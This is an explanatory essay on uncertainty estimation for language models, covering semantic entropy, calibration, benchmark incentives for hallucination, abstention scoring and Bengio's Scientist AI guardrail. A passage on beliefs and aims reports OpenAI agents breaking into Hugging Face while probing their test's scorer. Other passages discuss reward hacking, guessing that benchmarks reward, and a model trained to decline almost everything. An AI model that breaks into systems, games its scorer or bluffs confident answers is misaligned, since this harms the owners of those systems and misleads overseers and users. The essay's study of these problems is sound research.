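1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually checks this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose the five answers are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, of course" and "Sydney". Four mean the same, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

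$$H = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

Without the grouping step, the five different wordings would each have a share of 0.2 and the entropy would be 2.32 bits, as high as for five different cities:

| Five differently worded answers | Entropy of wordings | Entropy of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All name Canberra | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Four name Canberra, one names Sydney | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
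| Each names a different city | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

Some versions weight each answer by its token probability instead of counting the answers equally.

Five samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy. If the model's true probabilities are 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney, all five answers agree about a third of the time, and the estimated entropy is then zero. Grouping is also harder for less exact answers. "30 September" implies "sometime in autumn", but not the other way round, so they go into different groups even though both may be right.

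More seriously, sampling is worse at exposing consistent errors than arbitrary guesses, because a model can make the same mistake every time. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model returned 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. The semantic entropy of those answers is at most 1 bit, compared with 3.32 bits for ten different answers.

### Calibration before and after chat training

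Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, as for most image classifiers, but training usually passes over most of the text only a few times. This may help language models avoid the overfitting that makes many classifiers overconfident.

Early results fitted this account. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and others reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high reward, made it less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint this result.

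Suppose a model correctly gives option A a 0.6 chance of being right and option B a 0.4 chance. If it picks each option at those rates, it is right 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). If it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

These early findings come from questions with one-letter answers, so they provide little evidence about free text. Sadi and colleagues studied free text in May 2026 with five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions both in full and with the main subject missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer was correct and whether it contained a hedge, such as "I think" or "might".

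The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Those answers were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions, but wrong answers contained a hedge about as often in both cases. Across both kinds of question, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

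The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have made hedges rarer. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The study therefore shows that a reader can't rely on the wording of a short answer from these models, but it doesn't show how well the models would do if asked for a probability.

### Why a model might learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. In pretraining, they link writing true statements to recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and they classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements then satisfies

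$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the error rate on the test, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is tiny. If the model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and $\delta$ is close to zero, at least about 20% of the birthday statements it writes are false.

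Birthdays, unlike grammar, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

The formula implies that an honest model must be badly calibrated as measured by $\delta$, which compares the model's output with its training text. A model that outputs "I don't know" far more often than its training text does has a large $\delta$, but the answers it gives with 80% confidence can still be right 80% of the time.

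The other stage is the training and selection that follow. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine use this kind of scoring. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score of an answer is

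$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so answering with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, while a 90% chance gains 0.6. The eye clinic set its referral thresholds from costs in the same way.

Penalising errors is an old idea. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits the scoring rule to C. K. Chow, who studied when a recognition system should decline to answer. It notes that two current benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, already account for abstention. It also recommends a proper scoring rule for the model's stated confidence, which would distinguish an answer given with 80% confidence from one given with 99%.

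Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed the argument further. In their experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave four models from 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table derives the share of wrong answers from their published scores:

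| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants to lead an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

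Kalai and colleagues also told the models the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. With error penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so never answering would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. This is evidence of overconfidence, although a model that ignored the scoring rules would get the same result.

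Kalai taught this material at MIT in March 2026. In the published table, the check lowered accuracy but raised the net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, of all four models when they weren't told the scoring. The students' notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* by Horokh and Rizzo (2026), contradict the table by stating that the check lowers the net score in this case. Penalising errors is therefore enough to reward the check, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. Stating the penalty makes it possible to test whether a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

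### Objections to the incentive argument

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact or because its training rewarded guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both causes but doesn't separate them empirically. The distinction matters because new scoring can help only if the model has some usable sign that it doesn't know the answer. The answer-twice check suggests that models often have such a sign, since disagreement between two answers picked out many of the errors.

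*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with a reward that scores an expression of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. The model then declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%, though its overall accuracy fell slightly. A model that declined every question would also earn the full reward, so developers who use this method need to check that the model still answers what it knows.

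*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training on human preferences also gives models an incentive to sound sure. Raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so confident answers can earn a higher reward. This incentive may be stronger than the one from benchmarks, and changing the benchmarks would not remove it.

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing objects on commercial grounds, doubting that users would accept a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Xing adds that estimating uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. The check does require more computation, because it needs two answers and a comparison. But the 30% figure is less shocking than it sounds, because Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, already gave no answer to about a third of the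 SimpleQA questions. Those questions are much harder than most everyday requests, so a model could be equally cautious and still answer most of what its users ask.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is limited because users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that is cautious when a question includes a penalty may still guess when the question has none.

### Which classical remedies carry over

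Recalibration carries over to language models most easily when developers apply it to a score for the whole answer. Suppose a model was tested on 500 questions with known answers, and it was right 60% of the time when four of its five samples agreed. The developer can then report a confidence of 60% instead of 80% for such answers. This requires someone to mark the answers, and the correction can fail on new subjects, just as a temperature fitted on the original pictures fails on blurred ones. Applying temperature scaling to every token is less suitable because it can change the text the model samples, whereas it leaves a classifier's label unchanged. It also corrects the probability of a wording rather than of a fact.

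Averaging over several models takes much more compute when they are large language models. Few organisations could train five of them from different random starts, and ensembles of fine-tuned copies brought almost no benefit on the text tasks described earlier. Sampling five answers from one model takes about five times as much compute as generating a single answer, plus the compute needed to compare them. But all five answers come from the same weights, so semantic entropy measures the spread of one model's predictions and does not estimate model uncertainty in the Bayesian sense.

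Conformal prediction needs a list of candidate answers, because nobody can score every possible sentence. A developer can sample candidates and keep those that pass a threshold set using calibration questions with graded answers. If the samples include a correct answer for only 80% of questions, no threshold can reach 90% coverage. The developer must then draw more samples or allow the system to abstain. The coverage guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, which is hard to ensure when users can ask about anything.

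### Uncertainty in a conversation

Like Baumgartner at the Danish school, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the division into data uncertainty and model uncertainty doesn't suit a system that can talk to its user. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. If two dates are equally likely, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. This looks like data uncertainty because more training data wouldn't remove it. But the system can ask which country the user means, and the user's reply may reduce the uncertainty to zero.

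The type of uncertainty depends on what the system can still do. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an older engineering argument that the person building the model chooses the label to show which uncertainties they intend to reduce. They call for research on missing information, follow-up questions, and answers that explain the competing possibilities instead of giving one number. They also cite an estimate that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous.

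They also consider three objections to their position. The two terms are still useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label. Numbers are better than explanations when another program has to apply a threshold. And a model might learn when to ask questions from ordinary examples of conversations. They reply to the last objection that a model trained this way could ask out of habit for something the user has already said.

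*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps more of the old division between two kinds of uncertainty because they call for different actions. An ambiguous request calls for asking the user, while a missing fact calls for looking it up or passing the task to someone else. The paper agrees that the division doesn't cover all the uncertainty in agents, and notes that agents can pass uncertainty to one another when they communicate.

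Designers benefit more from knowing which action would help than which label is correct. The sampled answers alone don't show this, because two dates for the film could mean that the user left out the country or that the model hasn't learned the date, and semantic entropy is the same in both cases. One test is to add a country to the question and sample again. If the answers now agree, the system should prompt the user for the country they meant; otherwise, it should look up the date.

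## Whether knowing when you don't know is taught as a safety property

People who teach uncertainty in deep learning often give safety as a reason to study it, but they seldom return to safety when they choose what to measure. In the abstract of their NeurIPS tutorial, Tran and colleagues write that deep learning models are "bad at signalling failure" and point to "considerable safety implications" in areas such as healthcare and self-driving cars. They put "Safety" and "Graceful failure" on a slide beside active learning and Bayesian optimisation, but leave safety out of their closing takeaways, where they advise researchers to test models with calibration error and a large collection of shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had also given safety as a reason for their 2019 benchmark, citing Amodei and others (2016) on safe deployment.

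In 2021, Tran and Nado described their team's mission as developing models that "know what they don't know". They said this requires robustness to distribution shift and calibrated uncertainty, which they presented as requirements for reliability. They mentioned safety only as "Large model safety", one of three uses they listed for abstention.

Bursuc calls uncertainty estimation "an essential function for improving reliability and safety" in the ECCV tutorial. When DTU announced the 2026 Danish school, it mentioned fields where errors have serious consequences and said that models should defer decisions when appropriate. Hauberg told students in his lectures there that the uncertainty must be reliable even when the prediction fails, because otherwise it is "misleading and directly harmful".

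The University of Oxford syllabus does not contain the word "safety", although the course begins by covering when not to trust machine learning and ends with self-driving cars. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a lecture at the OxML summer school, Dietterich (2024) lists safety-critical applications among the goals of the subject.

| Course | Role of safety | Closest thing to a safety test |
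|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS tutorial, 2020 | Motivation | Calibration under many shifts; results for patient subgroups |
| Gaussian Process Summer School, 2021 | One use of a reliable model | Accuracy and calibration on shifted data |
| ECCV tutorial, 2024 | Stated requirement | BRAVO, a challenge in labelling street scenes |
| OxML lecture, 2024 | Motivation | Accuracy on the predictions left after abstention |
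| Oxford course, 2025–26 | Absent by name | Whether self-driving cars can recover from shift |
| Danish school, 2026 | Motivation in the announcement; requirement in Hauberg's lecture | Calibration under shift |

Most of these tests measure the quality of a prediction or an uncertainty estimate, not the harm a system causes when it acts on one. Oxford's driving topic comes closest to a safety test, because recovery depends on what the whole car does. The published slides and outlines set no safety standard that a system must meet before use. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* is about how to choose measures so that good laboratory results justify confidence in real use, which these courses do not cover.

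### Gal's case for model uncertainty

Gal is much more explicit about safety in his doctoral thesis than in the Oxford syllabus. The thesis's introduction, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, has a section called "Model uncertainty and AI safety". On his web page about the thesis, he lists this discussion first among the notable new material.

He is concerned with models that could endanger people by giving the wrong output. He says most other work on AI safety concentrates instead on reinforcement learning and problems such as reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in the process that trains it. He cites Amodei and others for reward hacking, while Ovadia and colleagues cite the same paper for safe deployment. Both citations are reasonable because the paper treats reward hacking and robustness to distribution shift as separate safety problems.

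Gal's first example is a doctor who uses a program to find cancer in MRI scans. If a scan is unlike the training data, the program may make an unreasonable suggestion, which could bias even an expert. A warning that the program is close to guessing would let the doctor discount the suggestion.

Gal's second example is the first death involving an assisted driving system. A component of the car failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky, and the error passed to the parts that decided how to drive. Gal suggests that a component able to estimate its own uncertainty could have alerted the driver to take over. We can't tell from the accident whether this would have worked. The component would have had to be uncertain about that image, and the driver would have needed to be alert and have time to react.

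He proposes passing uncertain cases to a person in critical systems such as power plants. He also suggests using a fast, simple model for most inputs and a slower, more elaborate one when the first is uncertain. This needs no human, but it helps only if the slower model is better on unfamiliar inputs.

### From doubt to less harm

These examples rest on an argument with four premises:

1. After a shift, a model makes more errors, and some of them cause harm.
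2. The model is uncertain about many of the inputs it gets wrong.
3. High uncertainty triggers a fallback, such as a person, another sensor or an emergency stop.
4. The fallback causes less harm than the errors it prevents.

If all four are true, the system causes less harm. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"* says that models are likely to be safer if they can express uncertainty appropriately, because people will rely less on wrong outputs and systems will take fewer harmful actions in unusual circumstances.

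The benchmarks support the first premise well, at least for the rise in errors. The harm from those errors depends on how the model is used, so a mistake about a dog's breed on a pet website matters less than a mistake about a trailer.

The second premise is much less secure. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner (2024) explain why with the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and used in Boston in winter. Engineers who expect the move can prepare the car for snow, but they can't prepare it for changes they haven't thought of. They also can't simply train a classifier to answer "none of the above", because no dataset covers everything that answer would have to include.

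Rudner and Toner review four families of methods and find no guarantee that holds in realistic conditions. Training a model to be uncertain about chosen examples may not prepare it for others. For instance, a medical model that has learned to doubt corrupted images may still fail on images from another hospital's equipment. They consider ensembles useful in practice, but not reliable enough when users must be able to trust a model's warning that it is uncertain. The assumption behind conformal prediction would not hold in any of their examples of applications where models are prone to fail.

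They are too optimistic about the fourth family, Bayesian inference. They write that exact inference would represent a model's uncertainty accurately and that only approximation removes this guarantee. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest available approximation, did worse on heavily corrupted images than an ordinary network. A better approximation would not be enough if the prior is unsuitable for the new data.

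They write that methods designed to improve uncertainty estimates do so in most settings and can add a layer of safety. This is a fair reading of the experiments, as long as nobody treats the extra layer as a guarantee.

### Whether the fallback helps

The last two premises depend on the system around the model. Suppose a self-driving car meets 1,000 unusual scenes and misreads 100 of them, and each error costs 10 units of harm. With no fallback, the total is 1,000. Now add a warning that stops the car in 80 of the scenes it misreads and in 90 of those it reads correctly. If a stop costs 1 unit, the total falls to

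$$20 \times 10 + 170 \times 1 = 370.$$

On a busy motorway, a sudden stop might cost 6 units instead. The total is then $200 + 170 \times 6 = 1{,}220$, which is worse than having no warning. In general, a fallback that prevents the harm from every error it catches reduces total harm when

$$\text{share of warnings that are errors} \times \text{harm of an error} > \text{harm of a fallback}.$$

In the example, the left side is $80/170 \times 10$, or about 4.7. Better uncertainty estimates raise the share of warnings that are errors, but engineers can also make the car safer by giving it a less dangerous way to stop.

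Some systems leave no time for a person to take over. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) reports that in the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, creating a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Gal also uses automated trading as an example, but his suggestion of passing uncertain cases to a person would be hard to apply at that speed. An automatic halt would be more realistic, though halting trades has drawbacks too.

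Even a person who has enough time may misuse the warning. Suppose a hospital's program misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and a doctor who glances at every scan catches 40 of the errors, so 60 reach patients. The hospital then adds an uncertainty display, and the doctor starts to examine only the scans it flags. If the display flags 80 of the errors and the doctor corrects them all, only 20 reach patients. But after a change of scanner, the display might flag only 30 of the 100 errors, and 70 would reach patients, 10 more than before the display was added.

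Rudner and Toner warn about this "false sense of confidence". They write that how an interface is designed, how it displays uncertainty and how its users are trained can make a big difference. Their recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't show how often real users respond well. The technical courses give little attention to how users respond. Tran and Nado list fourteen papers that used their software, and only one has a title about people working with a model: *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. For a more direct safety exercise, a course could have students give volunteers the same shifted cases with and without the uncertainty display, then count the harmful decisions in each group.

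### Beliefs and aims

The argument covers only harm from mistakes, even if all its premises are true. Calibration concerns a system's beliefs, not its aims. An agent that gives break-ins a 90% chance of success is calibrated if nine in ten of them succeed, and good calibration may help it choose when to try. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer in their test worked. More accurate beliefs about the scorer would not have made the break-in acceptable.

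Research agendas make a similar distinction. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists four problems: robustness to unusual situations, monitoring, alignment with human values, and wider risks in how people handle AI. Most of what the uncertainty courses teach belongs to the first two. CSET's series on AI safety also separates specification, or telling a system what to do, from robustness.

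Some newcomers see a divide between the two research communities. In *arradiat's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, arradiat was surprised to find no mention of Bayesian deep learning or uncertainty quantification in current safety literature. The CSET report shows that the topic isn't entirely absent. This is one reader's impression, but it fits the difference in subject matter. Alignment researchers often study deception and control, which calibration error doesn't measure.

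Uncertainty can be indirectly relevant to a system's aims, if the system is unsure what people want and is built to act cautiously as a result. Suppose an assistant is told to "clear the old files" and assigns a 90% probability to this meaning temporary files and a 10% probability to it including the only copy of the accounts. If it considers both readings, it can ask before deleting anything, but it still needs a rule that makes it ask, because an accurate probability doesn't by itself determine what the assistant does.

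### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues base a much stronger safety claim on uncertainty. They propose a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. It could help with research or act as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions.

The system has two parts. A world model produces theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

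$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{theory})$$

Bengio and colleagues call overconfidence a safety hazard because it can cause a guardrail to allow a harmful action. They say that ordinary training often lets a model settle on one of several equally good explanations. Suppose two equally probable theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a proposed action a 40% chance of causing harm and the other gives it no chance. Averaging the two gives a 20% chance of harm, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. A model that commits to one theory might settle on the one that predicts no harm and let the action through.

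The Bayesian neural networks in the courses average over settings of a network's weights, while the Scientist AI averages over causal theories that a network generates. The poor results of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on corrupted pictures are therefore not direct evidence against the Scientist AI. The proposal still depends on a prior. Bengio and colleagues favour simple theories, so a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it.

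In the usual form of this prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability. If the theory that predicts harm needs ten more bits than the one that predicts no harm, and both fit the data equally well, it gets 1/1,025 of the probability. The estimated chance of harm falls from 20% to about 0.04%, and the guardrail allows the action. More data might correct the estimate, but a guardrail matters most before the harm has happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language for stating theories is important, and that it is still an open question whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

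One possible remedy is to give the guardrail a range for the probability of harm instead of a single estimate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests checking the upper end of the range, so that the system can deploy an action, abstain or defer. If different reasonable priors put the chance of harm anywhere between 0.04% and 20%, the guardrail uses the 20% figure. This is more cautious, but it would block more harmless actions, and someone would still have to decide which priors are reasonable.

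### What the proposed proof covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the part of an AI system that makes predictions. It defines honesty as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". None of the uncertainty courses covers the last condition, which means that the predictor should give the same answer whatever the consequences, and never a false probability meant to bring about an outcome. Training must therefore never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

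The training data also need special treatment. If a company states that its product is safe, the data include only the fact that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. This is meant to keep the predictor from imitating what people say, including what they say to get their way.

Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release an answer. It compares the predicted log-odds of harm from answering with those from abstaining, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. If the chance of harm is 2% with an answer and 1% without one, the difference is about 0.70. When the difference exceeds a fixed limit, the system gives no prediction, which can trigger a safe fallback if one exists. This rule improves on a simple limit on harm because it accounts for the harm that abstaining can cause.

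The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The researchers group possible predictors by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If at most one in a million predictors in each group were dangerous and training could multiply that share by no more than 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

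These two numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions and training never rewards predictions for causing harm. Their case depends on whether those arguments hold for a real training process. They concede, for instance, that a network might contain knowledge that its outputs can't express in words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of extracting a network's knowledge.

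The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard is, according to the paper, "a separate, credible question". The courses have nearly the opposite coverage, since the theorem deals with hidden aims and leaves out confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, which the courses teach students to detect.

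Other researchers see the proposal as one of several protections. *AI Safety* (2026) says it would complement checks on the system as a whole. For example, if an agent proposed a software patch, the predictor would first estimate the patch's likely benefits and harms. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as the most holistic framework of its kind, but notes that attempts to build in safety from the start usually depart from the standard way of training leading models. That makes adoption harder, because a company would have to change how it trains its models as well as add a guardrail.

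The full design is not ready for such a test because the 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data but provides no finished algorithm. In the shorter term, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing leading model to estimate limits on the harm a request could cause. They expect this version to offer weaker safety assurances, but it could be ready for testing much sooner. Developers could leave one kind of harmful action out of its training data, then check whether its estimates of harm rise when another AI proposes that action.
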